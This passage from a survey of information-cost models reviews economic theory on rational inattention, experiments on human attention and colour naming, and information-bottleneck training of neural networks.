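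Few economists dispute that processing is limited. Sims's oil prospector, who can learn only by drilling a test well, is an exception to the second premise, but a cost function can allow for his case by assigning an infinite cost to any unavailable signal, as *Rationally Inattentive Behavior* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2017) does. Most of the dispute is therefore about the third premise.

### One decision at a time

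The oldest argument for counting bits is Shannon's coding theorem, which applies to long runs of similar states encoded together. In *Neighborhood-Based Information Costs*, Hébert and Woodford (2020) doubt that a theorem from communications engineering establishes the cost of attention. A person making a single decision has no long run of states to encode and often can't wait for one.

Half of the theorem survives in that case. If a signal carries I bits about the state, nobody can convey it in fewer than I binary digits on average, even once. The other half, that about I digits are enough, becomes much weaker. Li and El Gamal (2017), in *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems*, consider a sender and a receiver who share a list of random numbers in advance. They prove that the two can reproduce any signal in a single use with an average of at most

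I + log₂(I + 1) + 5 digits.

For a half-bit signal, this bound is 6.1 digits. If the sender and receiver share no random numbers and only need to keep the average distortion below a limit, the constant rises to 6 and the bound to 7.1. *Discrete Layered Entropy, Conditional Compression and a Tighter Strong Functional Representation Lemma* (2025) lowers the 7.1 to 5.5. With shared random numbers, Li (2026), in *The Optimal Constant for One-Shot Channel Simulation and Strong Functional Representation Lemma*, proves that I + log₂(I + 2) + 1 bits of entropy are enough. A code needs at most one digit more than the entropy, so half a bit needs at most 3.8 digits. A signal of 1,000 bits needs at most 1,012, so the excess hardly matters for large messages. Kostina (2026), in *Single-shot lossy compression*, similarly concludes that, for codes with stricter limits on distortion, mutual information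 is a reasonable proxy for description length unless the information content is too low.

These guarantees are useless for one project, because a single digit can always show whether it is good. Investors still earn less if they work on one project at a time. If they may ask an average of half a yes-or-no question per project, they can do no better than inspect every second project, which earns them 0.25 per project. They can earn 0.353 per project, the value of the best half-bit signal, only by processing many projects together.

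Li and El Gamal's bound also shows roughly how many projects that takes. For a block of n projects at half a bit each, the upper bound is 0.5 + (log₂(0.5n + 1) + 6)/n digits per project. This is 1.36 for 10 projects, 0.62 for 100 and 0.515 for 1,000. It falls below one digit per project only for blocks of at least 19. The investors also cannot decide on the first project until they have seen the last. Defenders of rational inattention point out that many decisions repeat, but this meets the objection only if people can also handle the decisions jointly.

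The coding theorem also assumes that whoever writes the message knows the state, and it counts only the digits in the message. *The Cost of Information* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) uses the example of a newspaper to show that rational inattention models the reader's effort but not what the newspaper spent on finding out the news. The theorem therefore suits the firm, which already knows its projects, better than investors who have to investigate them.

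### Different names for the same payoff

Caplin and colleagues argue for mutual information without using codes. Under their axiom, Invariance under Compression, merging or splitting states with the same payoffs does not change what people choose. Suppose half of the bad projects fail because of fraud and half because of poor engineering, and the investors lose 7 either way. The investors' approval rates should be the same whether an economist lists two states (good and bad) or three (good, fraudulent and poorly engineered).

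Shannon entropy has this property because it adds up across levels of detail. The uncertainty about a project is the uncertainty about whether it is good or bad plus the average uncertainty about the kind of failure. A signal that reveals nothing about the kind of failure reduces only the first part, so it uses the same amount of the budget however finely the economist divides the bad projects.

Other measures of uncertainty generally lack the property. Suppose the cost of a signal is the expected rise in the sum of the squared probabilities. With two equally likely states, good and bad, this sum is 0.5 at the prior and 1 once the investors know the truth, so learning whether a project is good costs 0.5. If the bad state is split into two equally likely kinds of failure, the sum starts at 0.375. It rises to 1 if the investors learn that the project is good and to 0.5 if they learn that it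 is bad, an average of 0.75, so the same report costs only 0.375. The investors would therefore learn more just because bad projects were divided into two categories.

To state the result, Caplin and colleagues define a uniformly posterior-separable cost as

E[G(posterior)] − G(prior),

where G is a strictly convex function that is the same for every prior. Mutual information is the case in which G is minus the Shannon entropy. They prove that, up to the price per bit, it is the only cost of this form that satisfies the axiom. (The requirement that forecasts of a continent and a country add up, which singled out the log score, has much the same effect.)

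### Learning in steps

Uniform posterior separability is itself a strong assumption, and the main argument for it comes from sequential sampling. People often collect evidence piece by piece and decide after each piece whether to go on. With a uniformly posterior-separable cost, moving from the prior to some intermediate beliefs and then to the final ones has the same expected cost as getting there in one step, because the values of G at the intermediate beliefs cancel. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) points out that if G may vary with the prior, the total can depend on the order in which a person acquires two signals.

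*The Cost of Optimally Acquired Information* (Bloedel and Zhong, 2020) starts from an arbitrary direct cost for single experiments and lets people combine experiments in the least costly way. Splitting the learning into further steps cannot reduce the resulting indirect cost. *The Indirect Cost of Information* (Zhong, 2018) shows that this indirect cost is uniformly posterior-separable exactly when gradual learning, in which belief drifts continuously with normally distributed noise, costs no more than a single experiment with the same information.

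This argument leads to a class of costs, one for each function G. Narrowing that class to mutual information requires the axiom about merging and splitting states, so the case for counting bits is no stronger than the case for that axiom.

### The same test at different prices

Mutual information depends on the prior, so the same experiment can use different amounts of two people's budgets. The 89% test carries 0.50 bits for investors who think a project is 50% likely to be good, 0.11 bits for those who are 95% sure, and 0.02 bits for those who are 99% sure. A laboratory would charge them all the same, which is why Gentzkow and Kamenica measured the cost of a test from a fixed reference belief.

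One reply is that the theory concerns reading rather than testing, and people who already expect a certain result have less to take in. Bloedel and Zhong give a more general reply. They prove that an indirect cost must depend on the prior, because people who learn in steps choose each step based on what they already believe. Zhong shows that this can happen even if the direct cost of each experiment is the same for everyone. The laboratory's fixed fee is therefore compatible with a cost of learning that varies from person to person if people can buy evidence in small pieces, but the objection still holds for a single test with a single fee.

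### States that look alike

If states with the same payoffs are interchangeable, no pair of states can be harder to tell apart than another. Pomatto and colleagues describe a task in which people see 100 red and blue dots and earn a reward for saying which colour is more common. The number of blue dots is equally likely to take any value in a range around 50, except 50 itself. With mutual information as the measure, the logit formula depends on the number of blue dots only through the payoffs, so people should be equally accurate with 51 blue dots and with 99. Real subjects' accuracy changes gradually with the number of blue dots.

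Hébert and Woodford argue that people seem to represent numbers by approximate size too, so the objection would still apply if a defender answered that most economic information comes as words and numbers, not dots. People asked whether a two-digit number is above 65 are slower and make more mistakes when it is close to 65. This objection is more damaging than the one about coding because it goes against the axiom that singles out Shannon's measure.

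### Two tasks in one total

Mutual information can also be the same when the amount a person had to find out differs. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, uses the example of health insurance, where people may not know what the plans cover or which health risks they will face. Suppose one plan is better for the healthy and the other for the sick, but their names, A and B, don't show which is which. An adviser who says "take A" conveys one bit about the plans and the customer's health together, but no information about either of them separately. If the customer's health is already known, the same advice still conveys one bit. Mutual information is therefore equal in the two cases, although the adviser has to investigate only one question in the second.

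Engh replaces it with

λ [η D(p‖φ) + I(C;X)],

where C is the kind of plan chosen, X is the customer's health, p gives the overall frequencies with which people choose each kind and φ the frequencies with which they come across it. The parameter η, between 0 and 1, is the relative price of finding out what the options are. When health is unknown, good advice costs λ times one bit. When it is known, the cost is η times as much. People in this model sometimes choose an option that is worse in every state, because ruling out such choices completely would require too much information about what lies behind each name.

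### Costs that treat some states as harder

The alternatives to mutual information all let people choose any signal, subject to an information cost, but they drop different parts of the third premise. Some make the cost depend on what the information is about. Others still treat all states symmetrically but don't measure the cost in bits.

A posterior-separable cost has the form above, but G may be any convex function and may vary with the prior. In *Posterior-Mean Separable Costs of Information Acquisition*, Mensch and Malik (2024) study a narrower class, in which the cost depends on the posterior only through its mean. One example is a cost proportional to the expected fall in variance. If investors who price projects with a squared loss faced this cost, they would learn everything when the cost per unit of variance was below 1 and nothing when it was above 1, because the benefit and cost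 of removing each unit would both be constant. With mutual information, they stop learning when the remaining variance is λ/2.

Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhood-based costs are uniformly posterior-separable. The modeller groups similar states into overlapping neighbourhoods and gives each neighbourhood N a weight c(N). In the version that uses Shannon entropy, the cost is

Σ_N c(N) p(N) I(X;T | X is in N),

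so people pay only for telling apart states that share a neighbourhood. One neighbourhood that contains every state gives mutual information back. For the dots, the neighbourhoods could be pairs of adjacent numbers. Someone who always says "red" just below the threshold and always "blue" just above it then pays for one full bit within one pair. Raising the probability of "blue" by 10 percentage points at each of ten pairs costs only 18% as much in total, if the pairs have equal weights. A gradual response is therefore cheaper than a sudden one.

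When the states form a continuous line, the cost becomes the average Fisher information, which measures how quickly the signal's probabilities change as the state moves. A signal equal to the state plus normal noise then costs c divided by the variance of the noise. Investors who price projects would reduce the remaining variance to √c. Halving the unit cost of information would lower that variance by 29%, compared with 50% under mutual information.

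Pomatto and colleagues drop the prior as well. They want a cost for producing information and assume that the marginal cost is constant in two ways. Two independent experiments cost the sum of their separate costs, and an experiment that yields a result only half the time costs half as much. They add that equally informative experiments cost the same and that the cost is continuous. These axioms leave only the log-likelihood-ratio cost,

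C = Σ β(x,x′) D(p(t|x)‖p(t|x′)),

summed over all ordered pairs of states. Each β(x,x′) says how hard it is to reject x′ when the truth is x. A doctor may find it harder to distinguish two viral infections than a viral from a bacterial one. For states on a line, they propose making β inversely proportional to the squared distance, which produces the gradual response to the dots.

Suppose a coin lands on one side 80% of the time, and each side is equally likely to be the favoured one. One toss carries 0.28 bits about which side it is. No number of tosses can carry more than one bit, so under mutual information, an endless series costs only 3.6 times as much as one toss. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, 100 tosses cost 100 times as much as one, which is more plausible if somebody has to toss the coin. But this cost fails Bloedel and Zhong's test. Because it doesn't depend on the prior,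 people could sometimes get the same information at a lower cost by learning in steps.

Bordoli and Iijima (2025), in *Convex Cost of Information via Statistical Divergence*, weaken the assumption of constant marginal cost, so that two experiments may cost less together than separately.

### Costs that stop counting bits

Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026), in *Modeling information acquisition*, define a much larger family, called f-information. Choose a benchmark distribution m(t) over signals and a convex function f that is zero when all its arguments equal 1. The cost is

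min over m of Σₜ m(t) f(p(t|x₁)/m(t), …, p(t|xₙ)/m(t)).

The cost is low when the signal behaves similarly in every state, because one benchmark then fits all the states well. For the right function f, the best benchmark is the overall frequency p(t), and the cost is mutual information. The family also includes every posterior-separable cost. Bloedel and colleagues show that choices still follow a generalised logit formula, with the exponential replaced by another function that depends on f. One member of the family, nested Shannon entropy, describes people who first learn which group the state belongs to and then which state in that group it is.

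Ui (2026), in *Information Acquisition with α-Divergence Costs*, isolates a subfamily with one parameter:

I_α = min over m of Σₓ p(x) D_α[p(t|x) : m(t)].

At α = −1, D_α is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and the cost is mutual information. At α = 3, D_α is ½(Σₜ m(t)²/p(t|x) − 1). Two states with the same payoffs can still be merged without changing the cost, so the family keeps the symmetry between states. But α affects how quickly the cost rises as a signal becomes more precise, and therefore how strongly people respond to incentives. Ui estimates an α of about 3 from laboratory data.

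Csaba (2021) explains in *Attention Elasticities and Invariant Information Costs* why this flexibility might be needed. With mutual information, raising an action's payoff in some state by 0.01λ always raises the posterior odds of that state after that action, relative to the odds after another action, by about 1%, whether the initial gap in payoffs was one dollar or a million. Csaba's cost replaces the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the related Rényi divergence, so the response can vary with the stakes.

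### The investors under three costs

The project example shows how much depends on the choice. Set the price in each model so that the 89% test costs the investors 0.23, as it does under mutual information at λ = 0.675. For the log-likelihood-ratio cost, let both β's be equal. The best signals are then as follows:

| Cost | Good projects approved | Bad projects approved | Good approved if all stakes double | Good approved if a bad project loses 70 |
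|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 71% | almost none | 95% | 71% |
| Log-likelihood-ratio | 58% | 1.3% | 87% | none |
| α-information, α = 3 | 61% | none | 73% | 61% |

The models differ most in the last column. Under mutual information, near-certainty requires only a moderate budget, so investors who already approve almost no bad projects are barely affected when a bad one becomes ten times as damaging. Under the log-likelihood-ratio cost, ruling out bad projects completely would take an infinite budget. The investors accept a few when each loses 7, but when each loses 70, no signal within the budget is safe enough and they reject every project.

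At α = 3, investors can be certain when they approve, but only if they also reject some good projects, because the cost is infinite unless at least one action is possible in both states. That is why doubling the stakes changes their behaviour least. Two cost functions that agree on the 89% test would give opposite predictions of how investors respond to a rare disaster.

### Inattentive markets

The choice of attention cost also affects whether markets work well. The First Welfare Theorem says that, under ideal conditions, no planner can improve on a competitive market for one person without making someone else worse off. In *Inattentive Economies*, Angeletos and Sastry (2021) ask whether this holds when people have limited attention for prices. Their planner cannot remove inattention, but can change how prices behave or replace them with other messages.

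In one example, people trade coconuts for money, and a fully attentive buyer wants 1 − p coconuts at price p. If the supply falls by 0.1, the price has to rise by 0.1 to clear the market. Suppose instead that prices are normally distributed and buyers can take in only half a bit of information about them. On average they notice half of any change, so the price has to rise by 0.2.

Larger price movements don't change the number of bits, because mutual information does not depend on scale. More generally, Angeletos and Sastry prove that the theorem holds if attention costs don't depend on the form in which prices convey the underlying facts, a condition closely related to Caplin and colleagues' condition. They also assume complete markets, in which people can insure even against the effects of their own random errors. This is unrealistic, but it keeps other sources of inefficiency out of the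 argument.

Without invariance, each person's trades affect how hard prices are for others to follow, and nobody takes this into account. If people struggle to notice small changes, a planner could help by making prices vary more, or by requiring shops to round $99 up to $100. If people struggle with volatile prices, the planner should stabilise them instead. The right policy therefore depends on how the theorem fails. Angeletos and Sastry cite a result by Hébert and La'O that a similar condition is almost always necessary for efficiency in a related class of games.

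In bank runs and currency attacks, each investor wants to join only if enough others do. Hébert and Woodford explain that if information costs are proportional to mutual information, investors can all switch abruptly at the same threshold, and many different thresholds are self-fulfilling. With the Fisher-information cost, each investor's response is gradual, and there is only one equilibrium.

### A cap or a price

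Whatever the unit, a modeller must also decide whether to cap the information people can use or to subtract from their payoffs a penalty that grows with the information they use. The two approaches gave different results when the investors' payoffs doubled, and a single cap covering several decisions behaves differently from both.

Suppose the investors review two sets of projects, both like the original example, and use half a bit on each project. The payoffs in the first set then double. If each bit has a fixed price, or each project has its own cap, the investors still approve 35% of the second set. But if each pair of projects, one from each set, shares a cap of one bit, they shift attention to the first set until a little more information would be worth the same in either. They then use 0.71 bits on each project in the first set and 0.29 on each in the second. Approvals rise to 43% in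 the first set and fall to 24% in the second, even though the projects in the second set haven't changed.

A cap also makes fewer demands on the cost function, because only the ranking of signals matters. Any increasing function of mutual information, such as its square, gives the same set of permitted signals. The costs of Csaba and Ui, for α below 1 and other than −1, are both increasing functions of one quantity,

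(1/(a − 1)) Σₜ (Σₓ p(x) p(t|x)^a)^(1/a), with a = (1 − α)/2.

Under equivalent caps they are therefore the same model, and they differ only when people pay for information at a price.

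## Experiments on human choice and naming

The rival cost functions predict different mistakes, so experimenters can use people's mistakes to help choose between them. They cannot observe what a person attended to or believed, so they give the person the same kind of problem many times, knowing the true state each time, and record how often the person takes each action in each state.

Suppose two states are equally likely, and someone chooses action a in 74% of the trials with state 1 and 40% of those with state 2. When they choose a, the probability of state 1 is 0.74/(0.74 + 0.40), or 65%. Economists call this the revealed posterior for a. If each action follows from a single signal, the revealed posterior is the belief a Bayesian must have held when choosing a. If several signals lead to a, it is the average of the beliefs those signals produce.

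### What any cost of information implies

*Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition* (Caplin and Dean, 2014) developed a test of rational inattention that works for any cost of information. The test has two conditions. No Improving Action Switches requires each action to be the best one available at its revealed posterior, a condition that Mensch's test of persuasion also uses. No Improving Attention Cycles requires that people could not have earned more in total by swapping information between decision problems.

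For example, suppose someone is right 80% of the time when a correct answer earns 5 points, but only 70% of the time when it earns 95. They earn 4 + 66.5 = 70.5 points on average from one problem of each kind. If they had used the better information on the 95-point problem and the worse on the 5-point problem, they would have averaged 3.5 + 76 = 79.5 points. The total cost of information would have been the same, so no such cost can explain their choices. Any choices that meet both conditions are consistent with some cost of information.

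Mutual information leaves only the price λ free, so it makes much sharper predictions. For any state x and any two actions in use, the optimality conditions from the investors' problem give

log p(x|a) − log p(x|b) = (u(a,x) − u(b,x))/λ.

A person's accuracy in one problem therefore determines λ, which determines their accuracy in every other problem. The model also predicts that changing the prior does not change the posteriors, as long as the prior remains between them. Every uniformly posterior-separable cost shares this prediction, so a failure would be evidence against this whole class of costs, including Shannon's.

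### Counting red balls

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) tested the model on students in New York. The students saw 100 red and blue balls on a screen and chose between actions whose payoffs depended on the number of red ones. Each student faced the same problem 50 to 75 times, with the balls in new positions each time. There was no time limit, and students had little to gain by finishing early because they had to stay until everyone else had finished. They could have counted the balls, but very few did.

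When the size of the payoffs mattered, Dean and Neligh paid in points, each adding one percentage point to the chance of winning a fixed prize. Under expected utility theory, people value these points in proportion to their number, which may not be true of money.

One experiment tested whether people change what they attend to. The screen showed either 49 or 51 red balls. A safe action always paid 50 points, and a risky one paid a little less with 49 red balls and a little more with 51. Adding a third action, which paid 100 with 49 red balls and nothing with 51, made knowing the number much more valuable. With 51 red balls, the 28 students then took the risky action in 56% of trials, up from 28%. Matějka and McKay had predicted this kind of rise, which neither a signal of fixed quality nor a randomly fluctuating utility can produce.

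### Accuracy rises too slowly with reward

In a second experiment, 52 students guessed whether there were 49 or 51 red balls. A correct guess earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 points towards a $40 prize. Both general conditions held in the pooled data, and 81% of the students showed no significant violation of either. Most students therefore behaved as if they weighed rewards against some cost of attention.

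That cost did not appear to be proportional to mutual information. The table compares the observed accuracy with two versions of the model. One sets the cost per nat to match the accuracy at the 5-point reward, and the other uses the single value that best fits the accuracy at all four rewards, about 72 points per nat.

| Points for a correct guess | 5 | 40 | 70 | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed accuracy | 67% | 71% | 72% | 75% |
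| Mutual information, price from the 5-point trials | 67% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Mutual information, best single price | 52% | 64% | 73% | 79% |

People who are right 67% of the time for a reward of 5 points must need little effort to get information, so they should hardly ever be wrong for 95 points. But the students made only about a quarter fewer mistakes when the reward was 19 times as large.

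Pooling different people can exaggerate how slowly accuracy responds to rewards. Some students were nearly always right even for 5 points, and others were close to guessing even for 95, so neither group could respond much. Dean and Neligh therefore also compared pairs of rewards for each student separately. Of 221 comparisons, 66 showed a significantly slower response than mutual information predicts, and 8 showed a significantly faster one.

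Ui uses the same data to estimate α, which is −1 for mutual information. If all the students have the same information cost function, the estimate is about 24. If the unit cost of information varies between students but α does not, the estimate falls to 3.18, because differences between students then account for much of the flatness. The second estimate better describes how a single person behaves.

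Suppose someone is right 80% of the time. If the reward doubles, mutual information predicts that their accuracy will rise to 94%, whereas α = 3 predicts 86%. To be right 99% of the time, they would need 3.3 times the original reward under mutual information and more than 400 times at α = 3. If α = 3 is correct, raising the stakes would reduce mistakes but still leave many.

Ui's estimate is weaker evidence about which cost is right, because this experiment cannot distinguish α-information from a posterior-separable cost that Dean and Neligh fitted. The costs have the same mathematical form when the two states are equally likely and the choices are symmetric.

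### Is there a fixed budget?

If the students had a fixed information budget, their accuracy would not depend on the reward, just as investors with a fixed budget of half a bit approved the same share of projects when every payoff doubled.

In *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2026) turn this prediction into a general test of any model where the set of possible signals is fixed. Data from the ball experiment clearly fail the test. So do data from an experiment in which people saw 24 polygons and judged whether more of them had seven sides or nine. Their accuracy rose from 63% when a correct answer earned 1 point to 69% when it earned 16. People who had to say whether a screen showed 38, 39, 40, 41 or 42 dots also did better when the reward was higher.

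Reward made no detectable difference when the same people judged angles between 35 and 55 degrees. Caplin, Martin and colleagues suggest that extra effort helps little with such a task. People can recount dots, but looking at an angle for longer may not make it clearer. Reward also mattered less in the harder versions of the polygon experiment. A cap may therefore describe tasks in which people soon reach the limit of their eyesight or judgement, while a price describes counting better.

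In another task, people judged whether three or four of seven equations were correct. They were right 83% of the time with 5 points at stake and 84% with 95 points at stake. The difference was not significant, so the test did not reject a cap. This is weak evidence for a cap, because accuracy had little room to improve and the task compared only two rewards, which left little chance of detecting a response to the reward.

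### When the prior moves

In their third experiment, Dean and Neligh kept the reward at $10 and varied the probability that the screen showed 47 red balls instead of 53. The 54 students knew this probability, which was 50%, 60%, 75% or 85%.

Suppose a student's revealed posteriors for 47 are 0.7 and 0.3 when the two states are equally likely. At a prior of 0.6, the theory predicts the same two posteriors, but 0.7 should now occur three quarters of the time. At a prior of 0.75, which is outside the range between them, the student should stop looking and always bet on 47.

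The students' behavior changed in the direction the theory predicts, but by less. About 30% of those predicted to stop looking always made the same bet, compared with between 0% and 13% of the others. Dean and Neligh point out that the balls may be easier to judge on some trials, which would tempt even a rationally inattentive person to look, so the theory may fit better than these figures suggest.

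Students who should have kept looking had roughly the same posteriors as before, and only one of six comparisons showed a significant difference, at the 10% level. But the three groups had only 28, 10 and 8 people, too few to rule out moderate changes. The experiment gives clearer evidence that people use the prior. At priors up to 75%, the students as a group responded to the changed odds well enough to satisfy No Improving Action Switches, and at 85% they were right at its boundary.

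### Similar states are harder to tell apart

In Dean and Neligh's fourth experiment, 23 students earned $10 for correctly saying whether more than 50 of the balls were red. In the widest version, the number of red balls could be anything from 41 to 60. Mutual information predicts equal accuracy with 51 red balls and with 60, but each additional ball away from 50 raised accuracy by about three percentage points. Dewan and Neligh found that the prediction failed in the same way in another perceptual task.

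Psychologists have long plotted how often people give a certain answer as a stimulus gets stronger. The curve is usually S-shaped, steep near the point where the right answer changes and flat far from it. Zhang (2025), in *A Costly-information Foundation for Psychometric Curves*, derives this shape from Hébert and Woodford's Fisher-information cost, assuming that all stimulus strengths are equally likely and that one answer becomes steadily more rewarding as the strength rises. Higher stakes make the predicted curve steeper in the middle. The S shape alone is not strong evidence for optimal attention, because psychologists also derive it from random noise in perception or from evidence that accumulates until a person decides.

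Dean and Neligh looked for one information cost that could explain both people's slow response to reward and their confusion of similar states. Adding Hébert and Woodford's neighbourhoods to Shannon entropy hardly improved the joint fit, because the model still predicted too strong a response to reward. The fit improved greatly when Dean and Neligh also replaced Shannon entropy with a more flexible measure of uncertainty. The resulting model scored 647 on the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra parameters, compared with 1,689 for mutual information (lower is better).

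Even the best-fitting cost may be wrong. It is posterior-separable, and *Attention and Social Learning* (2026) reports Denti's (2022) finding that Dean and Neligh's subjects violate conditions that every posterior-separable cost implies. Ui's α-information can match how subjects respond to reward, but not how they confuse similar states. The evidence against mutual information is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular replacement.

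### Attention in games

In all these experiments, the experimenter set the odds and the rewards, but in a market they depend partly on what other people do. In *Rational Inattention in Games*, Almog and Martin (2024) had a fully informed seller make a take-it-or-leave-it offer to a buyer, who could work out the product's value only with mental effort. When the experimenters raised the seller's payoff from not making a sale, sellers asked for the high price more often. Buyers then made fewer mistakes about products of a given value, which suggests that they were more attentive because a careless purchase had become riskier. An attention cost based on mutual information could not fully explain the change, but another class of attention costs could.

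People seem worse at predicting how attentive others will be. In the *Attention and Social Learning* experiment, most subjects did not treat people with higher rewards for accuracy as better informed. This matters for models such as Bloedel and Segal's, in which a sender designs a message by predicting how closely the receiver will read it.

### Colour names and the information bottleneck

Tests of the information bottleneck on people instead take the amount of information people use as given, and check whether they could have learned more about the relevance variable with the same amount.

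The best-known case is colour naming. For the World Color Survey, researchers showed 330 coloured chips, one at a time, to speakers of 110 unwritten languages and asked them to name each one. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* gives an average of 24 speakers per language. The languages divide the colours very differently, and some have far fewer colour words than others.

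*Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle* (Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues, 2018) treats the speaker's mental representation of a colour as the state x, the word as the signal t and the colour itself as the relevance variable y. A language's complexity is I(X;T), and its accuracy is I(T;Y). For example, three sharply defined and equally common words have a complexity of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Adding words can convey more about the colour but makes the system more complex.

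They found that the languages lie close to the information curve. The average gap is 0.18 bits in the journal version of the study, also from 2018, so a typical language conveys at most about 0.18 bits less about colour than the best possible system of the same complexity. Differences in the trade-off parameter β account for much of the variation between languages.

Very different ways of grouping colours could be almost equally efficient, so a language can be close to the curve without resembling the best system. Zaslavsky and colleagues also compared the categories themselves, and found that the computed systems often look like real ones. As β rises, the computed systems gain new categories at critical values, in roughly the order that the anthropologists Brent Berlin and Paul Kay proposed in 1969 for the evolution of colour words. The best systems also have soft boundaries, so a theory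 of efficient naming can explain why speakers disagree about colours between categories. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the approach to names for objects and animals.

The curve depends on assumptions about what speakers need to talk about. *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, which reuses the colour model, lists the model's main ingredients as a map of how similar colours look, a distribution of how often people need to name each colour, and a level of noise in perception. If any of these is wrong, a language's calculated distance from the curve is wrong too.

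Later studies have mostly examined how languages become efficient. Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022) replicated the bottleneck model in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* and combined it with a model of how learners pick up colour words, to separate the effects of learning a language from those of using it. *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) attributes efficiency to learning and use together, with each generation learning its words from the previous one and then communicating with them.

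Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021), in *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, trained pairs of neural networks to play a game in which one had to tell the other which colour it had seen. The networks developed naming systems that balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, but this depended on their having to use discrete symbols, as people use words. Efficient colour names may therefore be a general result of communicating with discrete symbols, and closeness to the information bottleneck curve does not show that anything peculiar to human brains produced them.

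### How much evidence people use

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania have applied the same method to individual decisions in an earlier experiment, in which people predicted the colour of beads drawn from one of two hidden jars. The jar in use switched at random from time to time, so people had to decide how much weight to give to past draws. Most people's accuracy was well below the highest possible, but close to the highest achievable with the amount of information they used.

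*A Study on Information-Efficient Inference in Human Decision-Making* (Li, 2025), an undergraduate thesis from the same group, tested this on a different task. People saw five shapes for a second or two, some of them strong evidence and others weak, and guessed which of two racehorses the shapes pointed to. Here x is the set of shapes, t the person's guess and y the correct horse. In the main version, the performance of 53 of 60 people was statistically indistinguishable from the bottleneck's upper bound, although they used very different amounts of information.

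People also moved along the bound when conditions changed. They used more information, and guessed better, when they saw the shapes for 1.75 seconds instead of 0.75. They did the same when each guess won or lost them about a quarter of a cent instead of nothing, although the effect of reward on guess quality fell just short of significance in one of Li's analyses. *Humans are resource-rational predictors in a sequence learning task* reports a similar pattern for people predicting the next item in a sequence. Most were close to the best accuracy possible for the amount of information they used, but far from the best possible overall.

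Closeness to the bound does not show that people deliberately economise on information, although the title of the group's 2025 paper, *Suboptimal human decision-making reflects an efficient information bottleneck on inference* (Parker, Li and colleagues), may suggest it. In the project example, an analyst who miscopies 11% of the dossiers, good and bad alike, lies exactly on the information curve, whether the errors come from saving effort or from a faulty keyboard. Li likewise expects people to be on the bound if they weigh the evidence correctly and then add a certain kind of random noise to their choices. Closeness to the bound is therefore evidence that people's errors are mostly noise and not bias, but it does not explain the noise or show that they used the right amount of information for the reward on offer. The changes with viewing time and reward are better evidence that people adjust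 how much information they use.

How close people come to the bound also depends on the task. Li designed one version in which giving every shape equal weight was almost as good as the ideal strategy, and the performance of 29 of 30 people was indistinguishable from the bound. In another version, the strong shapes were much more informative than the weak ones, so equal weighting wasted information. Only half of the 30 people there clearly matched the bound, and 11 matched the curve for equal weighting instead.

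## The information bottleneck in neural networks and language models

A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output through a series of layers. Each layer is a list of numbers computed from the layer before, so one can treat it as a signal t about the input x, with the correct label as the relevance variable y. Some engineers penalise I(X;T) during training to keep it low. This works, with modest benefits. Other researchers have measured I(X;T) in networks trained without the penalty and argued that ordinary training compresses the input anyway. That claim is still in dispute, largely because the information in a layer is so hard to measure.

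### Training with a price on information

The bottleneck's own algorithm needs the overall frequencies p(t) and the predictions p(y|t), and computing either means summing over every possible input. That is easy for two kinds of dossier and hopeless for photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace both with guesses that a computer can evaluate. A fixed distribution r(t) stands in for p(t), and a second network, the decoder, supplies a prediction q(y|t). The guesses give a bound on each mutual information:

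I(X;T) ≤ E[D(p(t|x)‖r(t))] and I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[log q(y|t)].

The upper bound is too high by D(p(t)‖r(t)), and the lower bound is too low by the average of D(p(y|t)‖q(y|t)). Wrong guesses for r(t) and q(y|t) can therefore only make the summary look worse than it is, as in Kamatsuka and Yoshida's account of the algorithm.

The analyst's half-bit summary of a dossier illustrates the size of these errors. Someone who thinks the summary reads "good" 60% of the time, when the true figure is 50%, would estimate that it carries 0.53 bits about the dossier instead of 0.50. Someone who thinks each reading is 90% reliable about quality, when the true figure is 81.2%, would estimate that the summary carries 0.25 bits about quality instead of 0.30.

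H(Y) drops out, as it did for the client's log score, which leaves a loss to minimise, averaged over the training examples:

−log q(y|t) + λ D(p(t|x)‖r(t)), with λ = 1/β.

The first term is the loss that engineers already use to train classifiers, the log score with its sign reversed. The second is the price of information. For each number in the signal, the network reads the image and outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the signal is m plus s times a fresh draw of normal noise. Because the noise enters separately, the signal changes smoothly with the network's weights and the usual training methods still work. If r is a standard normal distribution, each number costs

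½(m² + s² − 1 − log s²) nats.

The penalty is zero for a number that does not depend on the image, which has m = 0 and s = 1, and 0.82 nats for a number with m = 1 and s = 0.5.

On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues got an error rate of 1.13% with the information penalty, compared with 1.38% for a similar network without it. That is 25 fewer mistakes on the 10,000 standard test images. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, gave 1.34%. Networks trained with the penalty were also harder to fool with deliberately altered images. Alemi and colleagues did not claim that their method was the best way to prevent overfitting, which would have taken many more experiments to show.

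Their best networks had an upper bound on I(X;T) of roughly 10 to 100 bits, although identifying one of ten digits takes only 3.3 bits. The bound may be loose, which would explain some of the excess, but these networks were probably still far from an ideal bottleneck. When λ rose above about 0.01, the bound fell below 3.3 bits and the error rate rose sharply.

### The claim that ordinary training compresses

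In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015) proposed the bottleneck as a theory of neural networks that had not been trained with it. Each layer depends on the input only through the layer before, so by the data-processing inequality neither I(X;T) nor I(T;Y) can rise from one layer to the next. They suggested plotting each layer's I(T;Y) against its I(X;T) on a graph now called the information plane, where the information curve is the upper limit. They argued that a good network should move towards this curve and that compression is necessary for generalisation, meaning accuracy on examples outside the training set.

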